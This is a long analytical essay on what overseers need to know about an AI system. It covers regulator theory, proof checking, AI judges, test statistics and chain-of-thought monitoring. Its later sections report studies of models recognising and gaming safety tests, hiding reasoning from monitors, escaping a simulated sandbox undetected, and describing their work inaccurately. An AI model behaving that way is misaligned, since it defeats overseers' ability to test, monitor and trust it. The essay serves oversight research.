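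Ruffini proposes a version that doesn't need probabilities for the system's states. He measures regulation by how much switching on the regulator shortens the shortest computer program that prints the system's output. He proves that a system and regulator that produce a large reduction are an improbable pair unless they share a lot of structure, meaning that knowing the regulator shortens the description of the system. Each bit of shared structure they lack halves the upper limit on the pair's probability. But this probability depends on a prior that favours short programs. An overseer who blocks everything can turn a long, complicated record into a string of "not done", even though a program that simple can share only as much information with the system as its short length allows. The theorem makes such a pair unlikely in advance but doesn't rule it out.

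### What the required models leave out

Apart from Virgo and colleagues' theorem, which allows an empty model however hard the task is, these results require more of the model as the overseer's job becomes broader. In the payment example, the overseer needed two marks when damage had one possible cost and four when it had three. Cruise control needs an integrator for steady hills and an oscillator for each rhythm of rolling hills. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the model becomes more accurate as the goals become longer. In Touchette and Lloyd's, the overseer needs more bits as fewer cases respond to the same treatment. Because the requirement depends on the job, two people who oversee the same AI for different purposes can need very different models of it.

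A thought experiment can test whether any of these models has to cover the AI's internals. Suppose the company secretly replaces the agent's network with another that computes everything differently but behaves identically in every possible situation. An account of the old network's computations would be wrong about the new one.

The models these theorems require would be right whichever network was running. In Wentworth's theorem, no later decision could depend on which network it was, so the file wouldn't have to record it. An overseer who needed a copy of the AI under the internal model principle would track the same signals with either network. Wonham notes that the controller's copy could be limited to the observable part of the exosystem, and the two networks would be the same in that part. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the overseer with the warning light could "believe" that either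 network was running, and its beliefs would still update consistently. Richens and colleagues' procedure would return the same probabilities for both networks. In Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, information about which network was running would remove no entropy from the agent's behaviour.

A modeller could get a different answer by including the network's activations in the state and making the overseer's task depend on them. For example, an overseer who had to keep a particular activation within bounds would need to know about that activation. The theorems allow this, but the requirement then comes from the choice of task.

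A more realistic substitution would use a network that has behaved identically in every test so far but would behave differently in some situation that hasn't come up yet. That difference matters to an overseer who will have to make a decision in that situation. If her evidence bears on it, Wentworth's theorem would require her file to reflect the chance that the agent will behave badly there, but not to describe the computations that would make it do so. None of the theorems settles whether she can estimate that chance from the agent's outputs or has to look inside the network, because they all take the overseer's evidence as given.

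## Overseeing by checking results

A thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of why the room gets cold. It turns the heating on when the temperature drops to one setting and off at a slightly higher one, whether somebody opened a window or the weather changed. An overseer like this would check the AI's outputs and reject the wrong ones without considering how the AI behaves or why.

### Error control and cause control

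Checking results is what Conant and Ashby call error control, in which the regulator acts on a deviation after it appears. Under cause control, the regulator acts on the disturbance that would produce the deviation. A cow regulates its temperature in both ways. A centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. If an experimenter blows ice-cold air past the cow, however, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows a rise in temperature with no fall before it, because the skin has sensed the cold and the body has already responded. The brain centre then serves only as a reserve.

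Conant and Ashby considered error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior". An error-controlled regulator can't remove all variation in the outcome, because it needs some variation to act on. Ashby had pointed out in 1956 that the better such a regulator works, the more it blocks the channel that brings it information. A car on cruise control, for example, loses a little speed at the foot of each hill before the controller compensates.

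Whether the good regulator theorem covers thermostats is disputed. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* uses a thermostat as its main example, and its diagram has an arrow from the system's state (the weather outside) to the regulator's response. In the comments, Richard Kennaway objected that an ordinary thermostat measures the outcome, the room's temperature, and has no access to the weather. He concluded that the theorem leaves out every control system that senses the variable it controls, which to him means every control system. Alfred Harwood, who wrote the guide, replied that his diagram showed a single moment, and that joining many copies of it would unroll the loop in time, with the temperature at one step affecting the controller at a later one. Kennaway answered that the unrolled diagram should still have no arrow from the weather to the thermostat, and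 that time in a real room doesn't come in steps.

Both have a point. In the unrolled version, the room's current temperature is part of the state at the start of the next step, so the thermostat sees some of the state and Wentworth's repaired theorem for regulators with partial information can apply. But the theorem proves only that, at any one step, the simplest optimal thermostat gives a fixed response to each observation. Real thermostats don't quite do that. If the heating comes on at 19°C and goes off at 21°C, then at 20°C it may be on or off, depending on which of those two temperatures the room reached last. The thermostat gives a fixed response to each reading only if the position of its own switch counts as part of the reading.

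Another exchange in the same comments is more relevant to oversight. A reader imagined a thermostat with no indoor thermometer that would use the outside temperature and a good model of the house to work out how long to run the heating. Kennaway replied that the model would have to include the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater, the people and pets in the room, the temperature next door and anything else the designer had forgotten, and that the installer would still need a thermometer to calibrate it. He also pointed out that precision temperature controllers, like ordinary thermostats, sense only the temperature. As far as he could find, engineers tune them without a model, by injecting test signals and watching how well they perform.

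The refund company has a similar choice. It could try to foresee everything that might make its agent pay the wrong amount, such as a confusing email, a customer's trick or an update by the developer. Or it could compare the payments with the orders, which would catch errors from causes nobody had foreseen.

### What a result check needs

The comparison works because the company has four things that are easy to take for granted:

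1. An outcome it can measure. Payments leave a record, whereas the company would struggle to measure whether the agent had left a customer feeling cheated.
2. A standard. The order shows what the customer paid and therefore what the refund should be.
3. A correction that works. The company can reclaim an overpayment or send the missing amount.
4. Enough time to apply the correction before the loss becomes permanent.

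Time is often the hardest of these to get. Suppose the agent handles 400 refunds a day, averaging $50 each, and a fault makes it pay every refund twice. If the company compares payments with orders every evening, it can overpay by $20,000 before anyone notices, while hourly checks over a ten-hour day would limit the loss to $2,000. More frequent checks reduce the loss but never eliminate it, which is Conant and Ashby's objection to error control.

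The company can avoid this limit by holding each payment until it has made the comparison. The agent still makes its mistake before anybody reacts, but the second payment never leaves the account. Whether a check counts as error control or cause control therefore depends on which outcome is being controlled. A wrong draft is an error in the agent's work, but for the company's bank balance it is a cause, like the cold air on the cow's skin. An overseer who checks work before it takes effect can in principle prevent all the damage without knowing anything about the AI.

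### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the strongest case for overseeing AI by checking its results. People and AI systems can write theorems and proofs as code in the programming language Lean, and Lean's kernel checks whether each proof proves its theorem. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes this check establishes the theorem without anybody having to read the proof.

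In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory in four dimensions. The announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, described the company's new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and OpenAI asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. Five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, took on the Yang–Mills proof.

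None of them needed to know how the AI had found the proof, or whether it was prone to lying. Amodei worries that a deceitful model could mislead its testers, but he is talking about tests that use a model's answers to predict its later behavior. The kernel checks the finished proof instead of predicting behavior, so a deceitful AI has to meet the same standard as an honest one.

The experts still had a lot to check. Douglas, Gross and colleagues write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. In early November they were checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory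 was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

A theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would soon be noticed, since the kernel should reject any proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because a valid proof of it will pass.

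Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code that month, Xena counts about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one of these papers, OpenAI announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who assumed that any result with Lean code had its main theorem checked by a computer would have been wrong in about one case in eight.

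Reading the statement can be a lot of work in itself. The company Axiom used AI to prove in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions the statement relies on take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena reports not having met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. AI agents wrote all the code formalizing a core theorem behind MIP\* = RE, a result about quantum computing and complexity. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how the team then went through the statement and its definitions by hand, together with an author of a paper on which the theorem rests, to rule out weakened conclusions and hidden assumptions.

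These audits require a lot of mathematical knowledge, but the precautions against the AI itself are crude by comparison. When Anthropic asked Xena's writer to look at 13 million lines of AI-written Lean code, the writer ran the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because unknown code could in theory delete all one's files. This precaution requires no model of the AI beyond the assumption that it might be harmful, and it would suit a stranger's code equally well.

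Lean tests only whether a proof is valid, and a valid proof can still misrepresent who did what. Douglas and colleagues found that the Yang–Mills submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which its construction rests. Overseers who care about credit need another check with its own standard. The First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, has about 30 expert referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The referees work double blind, so they score attribution without knowing which system wrote the proof, though they do need to know the literature.

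### What a judge has to see

Most AI output has no equivalent of Lean to check it, so companies often have a second AI, a "judge", read the output and report what is wrong with it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested what such a judge has to see. They treat the judge as a regulator and use the theorem's notion of a model as a partition, so the judge has to be able to separate cases that deserve different verdicts.

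In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI had three passages to answer from, and replied that they didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, since declining to guess looks like good practice. When the judge also saw the passages, it found that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

To measure the effect, Kumar and colleagues kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed only whether it saw the material that the output had to respect. One test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Three commercial judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 when they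 saw only the claims, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but scored almost the same.

The judges didn't need much of the source. On a set of 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge kept 98% of its recall, the share of real errors it found, but it raised slightly more false complaints, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36, and so missed the target the researchers had set beforehand. In another test, a judge given the source for a different question raised 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one.

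A correct answer to compare with can be a poor substitute for the source. For news summaries, a judge with the original article reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769. When it also received a good summary written by a person, its score fell to 0.618, because it flagged true sentences that the person's summary left out. For questions with a single right answer, the judge did better with the answer (0.919) than with the source (0.852). The refund company has a single right answer for each order, but a company that uses AI to write letters to customers does not, because many different letters would do.

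### When feedback makes things worse

Like a thermostat, an overseer also has to act on the errors it detects. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge's complaints to the AI that had written the output, let it revise, and scored the revision automatically. They tested this on instructions with explicit constraints (such as length and format), question answering, and arithmetic problems. The table shows the percentage of constraints met or answers correct.

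| Feedback to the AI | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Judge without the task material | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Judge with the task material | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Only told to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Exact report from a checking program | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On the instruction-following task, the uninformed judge saw the AI's response but not the instructions it was meant to follow. Its feedback led the AI to meet 90 constraints it had missed and break 331 it had already met. An AI that was only told to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. On a smaller sample, the uninformed judge's feedback lowered the pass rate in each of three rounds, from 85% to 68% overall.

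Kumar and colleagues also tested a more realistic case than a judge that doesn't know the instructions at all. They showed the judge the user's request with the constraints removed, as if the company had put them in a separate document. The pass rate still fell by 8 percentage points. A company could easily make this mistake by giving the judge its customers' messages but not its own policies.

In arithmetic, by contrast, telling the AI to revise was the worst option and broke 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an AI can reread its instructions to find what it missed, whereas it has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so it changes correct answers. Checking against the answer key never marked a correct solution wrong, but it raised the score only from 88% to 91%, so about three quarters of the wrong solutions stayed wrong. The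 AI was told only that a solution was wrong, not how to fix it. Even perfect detection is of limited use to an overseer without an effective way to correct errors.

The exact checks did best in all three columns, even though they are the simplest kind of error control. They compare the result with a standard and use no information about why the AI went wrong. This fits Kennaway's thermostat but doesn't fit well with Conant and Ashby's low opinion of error control. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different judge, the informed judge beat the exact check on questions and arithmetic, where the check didn't identify the mistake.

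Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before the runs meant to test them, and they tested 81 of them. Of those, 32 met their targets and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions they had derived from the study's cybernetic theory failed. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them. The broad contrasts held up. Judges did better with the source on most kinds of material, though it hurt in two sets of translations out of English, and complaints from uninformed judges never improved the work.

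The uninformed judges lacked knowledge of the task. No judge received a description of the AI that had written the text, yet the informed judges still improved. In one set of tests, the source helped judges find errors in answers from all six AI models. This gain appeared when a small AI model checked whether a complaint pointed at the right error, but it disappeared under a stricter rule.

Kumar and colleagues did not test whether also giving a judge information about the AI would help further. The AIs in the repair experiments were small models with no apparent reason to hide their errors. An AI that had learned which mistakes its judge overlooks would be harder to oversee by checking results.

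### Harm that comes too late

Checking results fails if the results arrive too late for anyone to act on them. If the refund agent sends a customer's bank details to a stranger, the company can apologise and change its procedures, but it can't undo the disclosure. Holding messages for review solves this problem because a reviewer can see the bank details in the draft before it is sent.

Sometimes the draft doesn't show the error either. Suppose the company moves its agent to loan applications, and the agent starts approving people who can't afford to repay. If the first missed payments appear after six months and the company makes 1,000 loans a month, it will have made 6,000 loans before the results show a problem. It can't hold each loan until it knows whether the borrower will repay, because it can only find out by making the loan.

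The company then has to act on information available before the result. It could check each applicant's income against payslips, which is cause control in Conant and Ashby's sense and still needs no model of the AI. But this works only for causes of default that the company knows about and can check. If the agent's judgment goes wrong in a way that payslips don't reveal, the company, like the imaginary thermostat without an indoor thermometer, has to predict what it can't yet measure.

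### Harm that leaves no trace in the log

Other harm doesn't appear in the records even after it has happened. Janssen describes two AI agents in the same organisation. One has access to a "deal room" with confidential information about a transaction, and the other can send messages to a trading desk. The log records that the first agent read a file and that the second sent a message, and both actions were permitted. But the organisation needs to know whether information from the file ended up in the message.

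The second agent may have repeated to the traders something the first agent passed on, or it may have written its message from public news. If both histories produce the same log, no procedure that uses only the log can give the right answer for both. This holds however clever the analysis is, and even with a technical guarantee that nobody has tampered with the log. Reading the message might raise a suspicion, but the traders could have learned the same thing from a newspaper.

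Cases like this are why Janssen requires a record to show each event's legal category and its connection to other events. Here the record would have to mark the deal room as confidential and the trading desk as a place where the deal room's contents must not go. It would also have to trace where the message's content came from. Similarly, a log of what the agent did doesn't show whether anybody with the authority to stop it had time to do so.

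Janssen defends this criterion with a logical argument and has not yet reported experimental results. He plans to give the same cases to three panels of experts, one with bare logs, one with logs that trace where information came from, and one with those tracing logs plus legal categories. If the panel with bare logs did as well as the panel with everything, he would regard the criterion as false or trivial in that setting. He also says meeting the criterion doesn't make a record honest or complete.

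The missing facts in these cases are mostly about how information flows between systems, which the organisation can record without studying either AI. Janssen notes an exception when information passes through a model's internal state. If a single agent could both read the deal room and write to the traders, the log would record both actions but not whether the file had influenced the message, because that would depend on what happened inside the network. The organisation can avoid this problem by never giving one agent both permissions and by blocking or recording every channel between the agents that hold them.

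### Work that is hard to judge

People can't reliably judge the quality of some results, even when they get them in full, on time and with every source attached. Research proposals are an example, because nobody knows how a project will turn out and experts disagree about which projects deserve the effort.

A judge with all the information it needs can also fail on tasks that have right answers. When Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to tell accurate summaries of long documents from inaccurate ones, access to the documents raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. On arithmetic, about four in five of the judge's complaints were false even when it had access to the problem.

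The standard for judging research proposals is also uncertain. Where experts disagree, a judge that always agreed with one of them would copy that expert's mistakes. Kumar and colleagues could usually improve their judges by giving them the missing source. For a research proposal, the equivalent would be the results of the research, which don't exist yet.

Suppose an AI submits proposals in pairs, one sound and one with a hidden flaw. A judge that picks the sound proposal 60% of the time would choose the flawed one in about 40 of every 100 pairs, and a judge that is right 80% of the time would choose it in about 20. Neither judge is reliable enough to be the only safeguard on important work. The overseer also needs evidence from outside the proposal, such as how often the same AI's earlier proposals turned out to be sound.

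## Overseeing through a model of behaviour

A tally of how often an AI's earlier proposals were sound is already a small behavioural model, because an overseer can use it to predict how likely the next proposal is to be sound. Testers build a larger model by sampling the situations they expect the AI to meet, recording what it does in each, and using the record to predict what it will do in the rest. The refund company could run its agent on 3,000 old claims, compare each decision with the correct one, and expect a similar share of mistakes next month. It could do this even with a rented AI, since the method needs only black-box access.

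Such a record is only the beginning of a model under Conant and Ashby's black-box definition, because the definition covers every input and testers can try only some.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the agent passes all 3,000 tests. If it fails each claim independently with probability p, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

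An agent that failed on more than about 0.1% of claims would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record, so about 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The real rate could be zero, but the tests are also compatible with up to about 1,000 failures in a million refunds.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives nearly the same answer. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the company would need about 3 million clean tests. At 400 refunds a day, collecting that many real claims would take over 20 years.

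The number of tests worth running depends on how bad the harm would be. If damage means a loss of 100, as before, the supervisor should allow an action when its chance of harm is below 1/101. About 300 tests without harm would bring the upper bound on that chance below this threshold. If damage meant a loss of a million, she would need about 3 million. She can therefore learn about moderate harms with a modest number of tests, but testing is nearly hopeless for ruling out rare disasters.

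The calculation also assumes that use resembles the tests. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test claims were in Portuguese, and the company then expands to Brazil. It has only 30 clean tests for Portuguese claims, so the upper bound is 9.5%. The company might learn little more from testing 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 claims, because the tests would not be independent.

### What a test measures

A wrong refund is easy to recognise, but overseers also want to know about traits such as honesty. The forum post *Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?* notes that tests of programming skill already give a model imitations of a developer's tools and parts of real codebases. Tests of traits also rely on assumptions about how an AI holds beliefs and acts on them. The post gives the example of TruthfulQA, a set of leading questions that assumes a model that has absorbed a false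 belief will repeat it when asked.

The reply that doubted the theorem's relevance treats all this as a question of validity, meaning whether a test measures what its designers think it measures. Psychologists have the same problem when participants lie, and they respond by running more experiments. AI testers can vary the prompt and setting to see whether the results agree, check whether the model understands that its statement is deceptive, and offer it incentives that should change its behaviour if the deception is intentional. According to the reply, many tests of AI traits will probably fail these checks, which would force testers to make weaker claims, but tests of skill are more promising because people can often verify whether the model did the task.

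Even with these extra checks, testers can only observe how the system behaves in tests, however much they vary the prompt, the setting and the incentives.

### Agreeing on every test and differing in use

For any finite set of tests, many systems could give the same answers on every test and different answers elsewhere. One is a table that stores a good answer to each test question and nothing else. Another is a system that detects whether a question belongs to a test and behaves well only when it does. Both would pass every test, but their results would not help predict how they behave outside the tests.

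A test record supports a prediction only together with an assumption about how the system's behaviour carries over to new cases. This is true even though today's models are not lookup tables. People often make such assumptions. Doctors, for example, assume that patients outside a drug trial will respond much like the patients in it, which is reasonable partly because a pill works the same way inside or outside a trial.

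Fresh questions are enough to expose the lookup table, but not a system that recognises tests. To expose that system, testers need cases that it can't distinguish from real use. If they draw cases at random from real use, and nothing in the input marks a case as a test, a system with fixed weights and no memory of earlier cases has the same average failure rate in the tests as in use. The sampling arithmetic then holds whatever computations the system performs.

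With worse tests it needs a strong one. Suppose the refund agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test and always knows when it is in real use. Only the tests it fails to recognise then count as evidence, and 3,000 clean tests shrink like this:

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Tests that still count | Upper bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.20% |
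| 90% | 300 | 0.99% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |

The agent in this table is a worst case. Whether any real AI resembles it depends on how often models recognise tests and whether they behave differently when they do.

### How often models recognise tests

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well a model recognises tests by giving transcripts to fresh copies of it and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that GPT-5.2 correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests. The model mistook 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests, many of them apparently from people who were trying it out or wanted help with schoolwork. It relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

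These figures show what a model can work out when somebody asks it and gives it the whole transcript. Williams and colleagues also counted how often GPT-5.2, in the reasoning it wrote while doing a task, mentioned unprompted that it was probably in a test of its alignment. It did so in 26.8% of tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer's intentions), 1.2% of tests for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and 0.018% of cases in real use. So the model could recognise nearly every test when asked but mentioned it much less often unprompted, and nobody can tell from the transcripts alone how often it noticed without writing anything down.

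*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that, in a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Whether an AI recognises a test matters to an overseer only if the AI then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is less uniform. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six of OpenAI's models in safety tests and in comparable real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models scored worse in the tests than in real use, whereas a model that behaved well only under observation would have scored better.

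Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also widest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose. So a model's idea of what its testers want seems to matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. That should worry overseers even though these tests erred on the safe side, because a model better at guessing the purpose could make them err in the other direction.

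*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 in which a model cheated less when told it was being tested, an effect that testers fear. The task had a deliberately tempting shortcut, and in some runs an added opening line stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and tested one artificial situation, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line is also a much plainer hint than a careful tester would leave. But if the result holds up, the overseer of a model like Fable 5.2 could underestimate its cheating nearly fivefold.

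In the same work, Fable 5.2 had an unusually low rate of cheating across a wider set of tasks. When peralice skimmed the runs that the automated graders had marked as cheating, the graders appeared to be wrong, because the model's accounts of its solutions sounded honest. A closer reading showed that the numbers in those accounts differed slightly from the numbers in the model's code. Trusting the AI's description of its behaviour instead of examining the behaviour would have made the overseer's record wrong, even if the tests had been perfectly realistic.

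OpenAI has also stated that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which suppressing internal features linked to suspicion of a test made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more.

Testers would like to measure how realistic their tests are and correct for any lack of realism. The essay *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that any such measure has to be validated against data from real use, so testers who rely on it still have to predict behaviour in real use from tests. Data from real use would be the best evidence, if testers could get it before release.

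### Forecasting from real conversations

Williams and colleagues came close to this. They took real conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and the researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast. After the release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates.

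GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% of real ones. Such a model would be near the top row of the table above. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between their simulation and the live system. Without those differences, their largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

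They also compared their simulation with assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but not on average. Of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better in 8. For an overseer, this means that a previous version's track record is a good predictor until something changes, and that the simulation is worth running because it can catch those changes.

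The method is no better than any other sampling at finding very rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least 0.003% of replies. Finding no misbehaviour in 100,000 sampled replies would give the same bound, which still allows 30 cases per million replies.

AI agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because what they do depends on files, programs and websites. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another AI to simulate the agent's tools. They showed a judge model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses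 and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% that a perfect imitation would score.

This supports part of the forum post. To test an agent well, the testers needed an elaborate model of its surroundings, but they studied the agent itself only through what it did there.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get the private conversations that make such forecasts possible. When Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts from public data correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A government inspector without access to private data may therefore have a noticeably worse model of the AI than its developer has. The refund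 company is better off because it can replay its own past claims before it switches to a new agent.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is an output, so an overseer can use it without access to the weights, provided the developer makes it available. Suppose the refund agent changes the bank account on a customer's file. Its reasoning might mention the customer's request, or it might mention an instruction hidden in an email from a stranger. The action is the same in both cases, but the second gives the supervisor a reason to stop the payment. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone.

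Monitoring an AI's written reasoning is useful only if the text reflects whatever drives the action and the monitor understands it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes limits at each step from the model's internal computation to its written reasoning and then to the monitor. If the AI can do the harmful thing without writing about it, text with no warning signs is very weak evidence of safety.

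*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring but warned that it might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning even when asked to, which made it harder for them to hide anything there.

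The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests leading models before their release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what an AI is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May, AISI warned in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that several of the properties behind monitorability could weaken. In December, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this was happening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December findings, that some of the properties are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

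The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on an AISI test of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had previously tested got past problems of about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in real use, where nobody tells them to.

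In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Still, for an overseer who relies on action logs, a log without alarms is weaker evidence that a model has behaved well than it was a year earlier.

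OpenAI's researchers expect the decline to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied what makes models better at reasoning without writing and at controlling what they write, two abilities they call imperfect proxies for monitorability. Models that predict ordinary text better also reason better without writing, as do models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase its control over what it writes, as can training on text that other models wrote. These are among the ordinary ways of making a model more capable, so developers can't easily avoid them.

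The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's safety document for the model, already reports a decrease in monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post that quotes the card, predicts that within a year monitoring of written reasoning will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now uses it for. The timing is a guess, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. Even so, an overseer can't assume that a monitor tested on one model will work on its successor. The monitor has to be tested again on each new model, for instance with a known number of planted violations.

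### What the law and theories of oversight ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already requires human oversight of high-risk systems and expects overseers to be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards are in place.

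Capacities and limitations are facts about what a system can and can't do, so a behavioural model is a natural way to describe them. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans while a senior radiologist audits its findings. If she knows one of the tool's limitations, such as a tendency to miss small bleeds in blurred images, she can check blurred images more carefully without knowing why the tool misses those bleeds.

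Tests are better at establishing what a model can do than what it can't. If a model solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything down, it has that capacity. If it fails, it may lack the capacity, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or it may not have tried. An overseer who reads in a test report that an AI "can't" do something should usually conclude only that it didn't do it in the test.

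Philosophers and psychologists who study oversight ask for something similar. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, explain epistemic access as enough knowledge to recognise and mitigate risks. Sterz and colleagues add that the level of knowledge she needs varies with context. Under this definition, she needs to know about the system's internals only if she could not recognise some risk without that knowledge.

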